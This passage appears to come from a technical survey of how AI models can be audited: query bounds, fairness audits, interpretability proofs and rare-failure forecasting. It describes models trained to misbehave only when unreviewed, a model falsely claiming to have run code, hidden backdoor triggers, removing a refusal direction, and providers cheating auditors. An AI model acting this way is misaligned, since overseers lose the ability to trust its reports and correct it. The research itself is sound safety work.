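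Each patch works on the same model in both families, and the number of the 24 models that return each label for that patch is also the same. An auditor might use these two facts to judge how hard the task is. For some patches, one model returns 0, eight return 1, eight return 2, three return 3 and four return 4. The response to the first such query carries about 2 bits in either family. Identifying one of 24 models takes about 4.6 bits, so dividing 4.6 by 2 and rounding up would suggest three queries for both families.

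The families differ in which models return the same label. In FAST, 16 of the models are numbered in four-digit binary, and four of the patches each reveal a different digit. In SLOW, the corresponding patches each single out one model from a group of eight. The labels are reversed in a second group of eight, which keeps the label frequencies the same as in FAST.

The table shows how many models remain possible when the auditor chooses the best queries and gets the least helpful responses. The last column is for an auditor who learns only whether the patch worked.

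| Queries made | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | | 1 | 17 |
| 23 | | | 1 |

The first query is equally useful in both families. In FAST, each later query halves the number of remaining models, because it reveals a digit the auditor doesn't yet know. In SLOW, later queries mostly remove one model at a time. FAST therefore takes 4 queries and SLOW takes 7. With yes-or-no feedback, both take 23, because each failed patch rules out only one model, as in the search for a hidden exception.

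The gap between FAST and SLOW grows with the number of models. For families of 1,572,864 models, FAST takes 20 queries and SLOW takes 524,287. Even with a fixed chance of failure as high as 50%, SLOW still needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the family, while FAST needs only about the logarithm of that size.

An auditor cannot estimate how many queries an audit will need from the bits that each query provides on its own. Two queries that each provide one bit may together provide two bits, or only one if they divide the candidates in the same way.

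Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers to behave like the models in both families, with 12, 24 and 48 models per family. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the intended ones, so the calculated query counts apply to the trained networks. This shows that ordinary networks can behave in these ways, but not how often backdoors found in practice resemble either family. A real auditor rarely has a complete list of the possible models and their responses.

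These results count only queries and assume the auditor has unlimited computing power. But cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient procedure can detect.

### Testing one property

Many audits check a single property of a model, which can take far fewer queries than finding every exception. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model refuses one group of users more often than another. With random samples of equal size from each group, about 3,000 queries in total are enough to estimate the difference in refusal rates to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Reconstructing the small model's whole table could take 1,048,576 queries. Estimating the difference takes fewer because the auditor doesn't have to predict any particular response.

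In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) look for methods that also show where the differences between groups occur. Their auditor learns a *bias probe*, a function that compares the model's responses across groups, without first building a copy of the model. The number of queries depends partly on an *inter-group star number*, which is roughly the size of the largest set of comparisons between groups in which a model could differ from some reference model on any one comparison and match it on the rest. When this number is large, a single difference could be in any of many places.

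The permitted error limits how much these hiding places matter. Ajarra and Basu prove a lower bound on the number of queries. One term in the bound grows with the smaller of the star number and 1/(2ε), where ε is the permitted error. If ε is 1%, this term stops growing once the star number reaches 50. A difference hidden in one comparison among a million hardly affects the estimate, so the auditor doesn't need to find it. But a second term grows with the variety of comparisons the class of models allows, so a very flexible class can still require many queries to meet the guarantee.

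The probes may also protect a developer's trade secrets. Ajarra and Basu show that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate fairness accurately while several models still fit the responses.

Experience with similar models can further reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to estimate the gap between two groups from 4 to 100 queries to a small classifier. The number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than access to the classifier's internals. But the auditing networks had learned from more than a thousand other classifiers whose gaps were known, and someone auditing a single commercial model will seldom have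 such a collection.

### Certificates for structured models

If a model is known to have a suitable structure, an auditor can also confirm its responses to a huge number of requests with a few queries. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study *certificates* in *The Query Complexity of Certification*. A certificate for a response is a set of answers about the request that guarantees the response, whatever the other answers are. If the small model follows "Refuse malware or weapons" exactly, the single answer "yes, it mentions a weapon" is a certificate for refusal.

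Certificates are easy to find for *monotone* models. The small model is monotone if changing an answer from "no" to "yes" can turn compliance into refusal but never the reverse. Suppose it refuses a request that mentions a weapon, asks for code, and has three other "yes" answers. A method devised by Dana Angluin goes through these five answers in turn:

1. Change one "yes" to "no" and send the new request.
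2. If the model still refuses, leave the answer at "no". If it complies, change the answer back to "yes".
3. Repeat with the next "yes".

After five queries, the model has refused a request whose only remaining "yes" is the answer about the weapon. Every request that mentions a weapon has this "yes" and possibly others, so a monotone model must refuse all 524,288 of them.

Angluin's method takes up to n queries when n answers describe a request. Blanc and colleagues found a method for monotone models that takes at most on the order of k^8 log n queries, where k is the largest number of answers that any response needs for its certificate. They also proved that any method needs at least on the order of k log n queries. When n is a million and k is 2, their method takes about 5,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, while Angluin's takes up to a million. For the small model, where n is twenty,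 Angluin's method takes fewer queries.

These savings depend on the model being monotone and on the auditor choosing the queries. Blanc and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows at least as fast as 2^k if the model can be any function, or if the auditor sees only responses to random requests. An auditor also can't check in a few queries that a model is monotone. If the small model complied with just one elaborate weapon request, it would not be monotone, and the certificate would be wrong for that request. Without a clue about which request it was, the auditor would again have to search hundreds of thousands of requests.

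### When the provider can change the model or its responses

So far, the model has stayed the same during and after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) sets the stricter requirement that the audit queries should guarantee that the auditor's estimate remains accurate whichever model the company switches to afterwards.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for very flexible models, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee of this kind than random sampling. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

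- The number of possible requests is finite, and the model gives one of two responses to each.
- Every request belongs to one of two groups, and the auditor knows which.
- After the audit, the provider can switch to any model in its class that gives the same responses to the audited requests.
- The class is flexible enough to contain every possible table of responses.

The auditor wants to limit how much the gap between the two groups' refusal rates can change. Under these assumptions, the possible values of the gap cover a range of

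2 − (a₁ + a₀)

where a₁ and a₀ are the shares of each group's requests that the auditor has queried. The responses to those requests say nothing about the others, since every table is possible. The provider can therefore set all the remaining responses to favour either group. Neither the choice of requests within each group nor the responses appear in the formula, so a random sample with the same shares gives the same guarantee.

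If half of the small model's requests belong to each group, an audit of 10,000 requests leaves a range of 1.98 for the gap. This guarantees almost nothing, because the gap can only lie between −1 and 1, a range of 2. Reducing the range to 0.1 takes 95% of the requests in each group, or about 996,000 queries, the same number needed for a 95% chance of finding a hidden exception. The theorem does not apply to estimating the gap of a model that stays the same, and 3,000 random queries are still enough for that.

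Simpler models are easier to audit in this way. Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets about people, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. On income data, the range was close to its maximum of 2 for flexible models based on decision trees and very small for linear models. The experiments did not include language models, so applying the result to them assumes that language models can fit almost any set of responses.

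Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit of B cases. The increase is at least

(N − B) / s_max

when N is greater than B. Here N is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap, and s_max is the size of the larger group. Suppose a model accepts 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 250 of 500 from the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. The company could widen it by accepting the 200 rejected applicants in the first group and rejecting the 250 accepted ones in the second, so N is 450. Even if the auditor picks the 100 most useful cases to check, the company can still increase the gap by 70 points, to 80. Like the previous theorem, this assumes that the company can build a model with any set of responses. In experiments with actual classifiers, the increases were smaller.

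A provider can also cheat during the audit by giving the auditor different responses from those it gives users. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in an audit of 400 requests, half from each group, changing two responses is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The paper also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up.

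An auditor can catch some of this cheating by including requests for which it already knows the model's real response. If 20 of the 400 requests are of this kind and the provider can't recognise them, the auditor has a 9.5% chance of catching a provider that changes two responses and an 88% chance of catching one that changes 40. The paper's countermeasure is therefore meant to force the provider to change many more responses. The provider must commit to responses for a large set of requests, and the auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read only some of them without revealing which. To hide the gap reliably, the provider has to falsify responses throughout the set.

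How much protection an audit needs depends on how freely the provider can cheat. Ajarra and Basu allow the provider to corrupt each comparison between groups with a probability below one half. A modified version of their method then takes about as many queries as the original, plus a number that depends on the level of corruption. Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditing networks could tell a classifier's real response to a query from its response to a different input. For this task, access to the classifier's internals mattered more than the number of queries.

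## What access to the model's internals adds

The query counts for finding a hidden exception assume that the auditor learns about a model only from its responses. An auditor with white-box access can also learn from the weights, which determine how the model responds to every request, including those nobody has sent.

Suppose the small model's code applies the 200-bit rule and then has one line that reverses the response to a single listed request. A black-box auditor needs about 524,000 queries on average to find that request. An auditor who can read the code finds the line and needs one query to confirm its effect.

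An exception can be hard to find even for an auditor who can read the code. A developer could store only a cryptographic hash of the exceptional request, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but nobody knows how to reverse. The auditor could see that there may be an exception, but would have to find it by hashing possible requests one by one. For the four-word trigger described earlier, this takes about two and a half hours on average at a billion hashes per second, compared with 280 years of querying the model. With eight words from the same list, it would take about five billion years.

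Neural networks are harder to read than code. Deciding whether a network built from standard components can ever give a certain output is NP-complete. An auditor therefore needs a correct explanation of how the particular network works. Someone who finds the weights that make a model refuse weapon requests may miss other weights that override them.

### Explanations supplied with the responses

A provider can keep the weights secret and still give the auditor an explanation with each response. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out when these explanations reduce the number of queries needed. Their auditor tests whether a classifier uses a certain feature, such as a loan applicant's age. Without explanations, the auditor can send random pairs of inputs that differ only in age. If age changes the output for more than 1% of such pairs, about 300 pairs are enough to detect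 the effect with 95% probability.

One query can be enough to show that a linear classifier ignores a feature, if the provider returns a *counterfactual explanation*, the closest input that would have received the other output. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the weights are 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for age. Between a rejected application and the closest approved one, income rises by twice as much as debt falls, and age stays the same. The changes are always proportional to the weights, so an unchanged age proves that the classifier ignores it.

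Other explanations help less. An *anchor* is a region around the query in which all inputs receive the same output. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor no more information than the outputs do, although typical anchors reduced the number of queries in the experiments. If the classifier is a decision tree and each explanation is the path through the tree, the auditor may need as many queries as the tree has nodes. These results assume that the auditor knows what type of model it is and that the provider's explanations are true.

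### From an explanation to a proof

An auditor who has the weights can check an explanation instead of trusting it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of small transformers into proofs of a minimum accuracy. The team trained 151 single-layer transformers, each with 8,320 weights and a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible sequences, so the team could also run every model on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

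The models share a simple mechanism. Each has one attention head, a component that combines information from different positions in the input. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller number would get, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest one dominates the output.

"The model outputs the largest number" is a description in the sense used here, and its mismatch rate is 100% minus the accuracy. A proof that limits this rate has two parts:

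- A mathematical argument shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, for any model with this architecture.
- A record of the calculation for a particular model gives that model's guaranteed minimum.

The proof's length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations, because the calculation is far longer than the argument. If the explanation leaves out part of the model, the calculation uses the worst possible effect that part could have on accuracy. A poor explanation therefore lowers the guaranteed accuracy but can't make the guarantee false.

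The table shows how the guarantee weakens as proofs get shorter, with averages over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction for shared inputs | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, without the correction | 2^21 | 34.9% |

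The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average. Roughly, if a model is right on (3, 50, 3, 20), (7, 50, 7, 20) and a few similar sequences, it must also be right on (3, 50, 7, 20). The number of cases to check then scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴.

The shorter proofs avoid even this by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately and adding the results. The total can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes either +10 or −10 to a score and another always contributes the opposite. The sum is always 0, but the separate worst cases add up to −20. The correction moves the average contribution of one part into the other before finding the worst cases, which gives the right answer of 0 in this example.

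Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model completely if the explanation were right. Running the model on every sequence leaves about 2^30 numbers, one score for each possible output on each sequence. The second proof leaves about 2^14, and the shorter ones leave between 2^12 and 2^13. Shorter proofs were therefore associated with a fuller understanding of the model. Among proofs that used the same simplification of the attention head, the guarantee was also higher for models that the simplification fitted better.

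Small errors were the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler matrix. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. The errors mostly do not reinforce each other, but the researchers knew no way to prove this without multiplying out the matrices.

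Sampling gives a tighter estimate of the mismatch rate than the shorter proofs do. If 10,000 random sequences produced eight mismatches, the Chernoff bound would limit the rate to about 0.17% at 95% confidence, compared with 4.7% for the second proof. The second proof's bound is certain, but it allows about 787,000 mismatches. Only the proof that runs the model on every sequence can show that there are none.

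### Explanations that assume no hidden structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded this work, doubts that proofs can ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, and that it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect otherwise.

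ARC therefore proposes *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess can change when someone finds more structure. For the model that picks the largest of four numbers, such an explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees, although estimates, unlike proofs, can be too high.

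To measure how good an explanation is, ARC uses *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the choices that the explanation has to specify, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation. ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves feed into a final OR gate.

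| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1%. This saves barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. The last pattern shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so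 one of them must be TRUE and the final gate always outputs TRUE.

In this example the best explanation is also a proof, but that isn't always true. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash, ARC would not expect anyone to do better than treating its output as random. The bit counts also depend on the probabilities assumed at the start, so noticing the OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely.

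Surprise accounting resembles the principle of *minimum description length*, which chooses the model of some data that gives the smallest total of bits for the model and bits for the data given the model. For the 256 outputs, minimum description length would select "always TRUE", a good short description of what the circuit does, but someone who has only that description must test all 256 inputs to confirm it. Surprise accounting instead takes the circuit as given and is used to explain why it always outputs TRUE. The 23-bit explanation makes the tests unnecessary.

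### Estimating a model's outputs without sampling

ARC later set itself the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at estimating a network's average output, as its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes. If the output is 1 for a catastrophic response and 0 for any other, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a response is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18, and estimating it by random sampling would take about 10^18 responses. An auditor who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates.

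ARC conjectures that an explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. Its *matching sampling principle* requires an estimate G of the average output of a model M that satisfies

(G − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M(x)]

within about the time it takes to run the model 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples, so for ε = 0.01 the method must match 10,000 samples. The explanation may be at most about as long as the list of weights. To prevent it from simply stating the answer, the full version of the principle asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context and measures the error over many contexts.

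The method must also be *mechanistic*, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce the estimate from the model's structure. If a model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, the method cannot conclude that other inputs also give 1 unless the explanation provides a reason. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. It also hopes to build the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to the training itself.

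ARC expects that these explanations may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm rather than a person would use them.

In 2025, ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then did this for simple neural networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. It calculates the mean of each activation, how the activations vary together and, for more precision, how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

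For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, about 328,000 weights in all, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. The advantage was greater for rarer outputs, which random samples seldom contain. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of fixed depth and small enough errors, the method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width of the layers and ε is the error. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε².

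The theorem and the main experiments used untrained networks, so these results can't yet be used to audit a language model. The error guarantee is also an average over randomly chosen weights, so the method could be far off for a particular network, whereas the usual guarantees for random sampling hold for any fixed network. ARC has since launched a public competition to improve the estimates for random networks.

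### Certifying claims about how a model works

An auditor of a large model can also run experiments on its internals. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, about 900,000 times as many as the models in *Compact Proofs*. Their certificates are statistical, with a stated chance of error. They point out that even someone with the weights cannot try every prompt, so claims about a mechanism are still based on samples.

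They prove that certifying a claim takes, on average, at least

ln(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the permitted chance of error. D* is the average evidence per trial, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that separates the real mechanism from the nearest one for which the claim would be false. If α is 5% and D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

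Tests that use only a model's responses can leave D* at zero. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal connections but exactly the same response probabilities, so no number of responses could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The main experiments concerned *circuits*, here meaning small sets of attention heads that carry the answer to a question. To test a set, the researchers ran a model on two prompts, for example about the capitals of France and Japan. They copied the outputs of the chosen heads from the Japan run into the France run. The test succeeded if the model preferred "Tokyo". A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

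For each candidate set, the certificate compares the probability of the observed results if the success rate is above the threshold with their probability if it isn't. It averages this evidence over the candidates and accepts the claim once the average reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% chance of error. This guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops. Reading off the observed success rate is much less reliable. With 100 prompts per set, it accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

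He and colleagues registered 223 claims about seven models, along with a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test each one. They certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The actual number fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, slightly more than the 80% the ranges were meant to cover. An auditor can therefore estimate in advance how many interventions such a test will take.

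Showing that no smaller circuit works takes many more interventions, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000, or roughly two for each of the 56,280 to 165,600 pairs in a model. At the same rate, ruling out all sets of three would take more than 11 million interventions even in the model with the fewest heads.

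Models with the same behaviour can have different circuits. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the circuit for this task had two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the smaller and larger models. A correct explanation of one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even if the same short description predicts the behaviour of both.

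The method also worked on refusals. In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests, the team removed one direction, a single pattern of activity, from the internal activations. The models then refused at most 1.4% of the same requests. The team needed 120 to 200 queries per model to certify that removing a direction stops more than 90% of refusals.

### Choosing among several explanations

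If several explanations fit everything an auditor has seen, the auditor can look for an experiment on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, repeat this until no permitted experiment separates the remaining candidates:

1. List all causal models that fit the observations.
2. Choose an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results.
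3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
4. Stop when the remaining candidates agree on every intervention up to a chosen cost.

If the true model was on the list, all remaining candidates correctly predict the results of these interventions, including those nobody carried out, so the auditor doesn't need to know which candidate is true. If each result is a yes or no and the candidates fall into C groups with different predictions, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case. Finding the useful intervention that takes the least effort can be NP-complete.

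Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, using images in which ink colour was related to digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on shape 26% of the time. Certifying what a network responded to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

The guarantee depends on the list of candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, certificates about that unit could be wrong with no sign of a problem. Twenty more random interventions refuted 69% of these certificates. An auditor of a language model would find it much harder to write a complete list.

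### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden behaviour

Changing a model's weights can reveal its behaviour without any explanation of how the model works. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the language model Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. One version, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers when given such a prompt. Each version had a control that behaved well under the same prompts.

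The researchers first tried ten standard attacks on the models, such as writing the start of a response for the model to continue. They collected 100 responses per model for each attack. The hidden behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the altered models and their controls.

They then fine-tuned each model on 450 overt examples of the bad behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. They updated only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters to make learning difficult. When they updated 5% of the parameters, every altered model came to show its behaviour more strongly than its control did. With too few parameters, neither model learned the behaviour, and with too many, both learned it easily.

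This fits the earlier finding that bringing out an ability a model already has takes much less information than teaching a new one. To compare models that differ in how well they learn, Kane and colleagues use the ratio

R = score after training some of the parameters / score after training all of them

A value near 1 means that the restriction hardly mattered, which suggests that the behaviour was already there.

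The method also worked on seven models from *AuditBench*, using examples related to each model's hidden behaviour but not identical to it. The team had selected models that showed their behaviour fairly clearly, so these were easier cases. They also tested for behaviour that nobody had planted, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search for prompts had failed to trigger.

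An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and each set of examples tests for only one kind of behaviour. A positive result does not identify what triggers the behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there. They also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

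## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. A test of 10,000 random requests has a 99% chance of showing no failures, but a service that handles a billion requests can expect about 1,000. If the test shows no failures, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion requests. To estimate much lower rates, an auditor has to learn more from each response than whether it was a failure.

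A failure can be rare because users seldom send the request that causes it, or because the model seldom gives the harmful response to a request it often receives. The small model with one hidden exception always fails on one request in 1,048,576 and never on the others. A model that samples its responses could have the same overall failure rate if it failed, on average, once in every 1,048,576 responses to each request. A random sample can't distinguish these two models, but finding their failures requires different methods.

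### Rare responses to a known request

A model that seems to refuse a request reliably may still comply if someone repeats it often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to each of five models, repeating each request 10,000 times. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

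Another language model judged the responses, and its mistakes may have inflated the higher figures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests, even if none of the responses were harmful.

*Importance sampling* needs fewer responses. The auditor samples from an altered model that gives harmful responses more often, then corrects for the alteration. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) is the altered model's probability, the estimate from k responses is

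(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose there is only one possible harmful response, which the original model gives once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives half the time. A sample of 500 responses from the original model has only a 5% chance of including it. In 500 responses from the altered model, it appears about 250 times, each time with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001.

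Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations, so they need white-box access. If the alteration is too strong, the model gives harmful responses that the original would almost never give, which makes the estimate less precise. They therefore mix the altered model's predictions with the original's, or use the original alone after the first few tokens.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is when harmful responses are much rarer.

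Pernice and Aranguri describe an alternative in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026). They blend the next-token scores of the language model Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer tends to refuse. As the original model's share of the blend increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly. They measure the rate for blends that comply fairly often, then extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model alone.

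They tested the method on harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts, to identify which would succeed at least once in 100,000. Ordinary sampling needed up to 30 times as many responses to do this equally well, and importance sampling was also less efficient. The test measured how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are.

Rewording a request can greatly change these probabilities. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. One rewrite of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore little evidence that the model will respond safely when another user words the same request differently.

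### Searching for extreme responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) divides the study of rare responses into three stages. The researcher chooses a quantity to calculate for each response, estimates how often extreme values occur, and then examines the extreme responses to see what they have in common.

They demonstrated this on a model with 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They wanted to know how often it would continue a story about a rhinoceros in text that is very hard to read, according to a standard formula that uses the length of words and sentences. Their method adapts a technique from statistical physics:

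1. Take one continuation, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours text that is harder to read.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, gradually strengthening the preference.
4. Combine the continuations from all stages, weighting each one to cancel out the preference.

The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that 8 million generations were enough to study continuations with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Estimates this small are rough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, although Dorman and colleagues think the order of magnitude is probably right.

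Many of the hardest continuations repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. A developer could catch these before the text is complete by using a filter that counts repeated tokens, which takes little compute.

The method doesn't require the model's weights, but the auditor must be able to make the model continue a partly written response. The method also needs a measure that changes gradually. If the measure is only whether a response contains working malware, almost every change leaves the result at "no", so nothing guides the search. Dorman and colleagues suggest instead using a graded measure that correlates with the property of interest.

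### Forecasting the riskiest request

To find out about requests that nobody has tested, an auditor can look at how risk varies among those that somebody has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a request produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment:

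1. Draw a random sample of requests from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability p, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many responses.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

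Suppose the line implies that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests then halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10^−1 for the riskiest of 100,000. An auditor can therefore forecast a request that succeeds one time in ten from a test of 1,000 requests in which the model almost certainly never misbehaved.

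The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line is a good approximation for many distributions, but not all.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

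Most of these tests counted only one fixed sentence of instructions as the behaviour, because its probability takes little computation to calculate, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

The team also tested multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere, with system prompts that gave the model different jobs and personalities. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A forecast matters most when no test prompt makes the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18.

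All of this assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool. They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires extrapolating over six.

The method also needs elicitation probabilities that vary gradually. In the small model they are all 0 or 1, so a thousand requests that follow the rule would show no trend from which to predict the hidden exception.

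### Why forecasts are too high or too low

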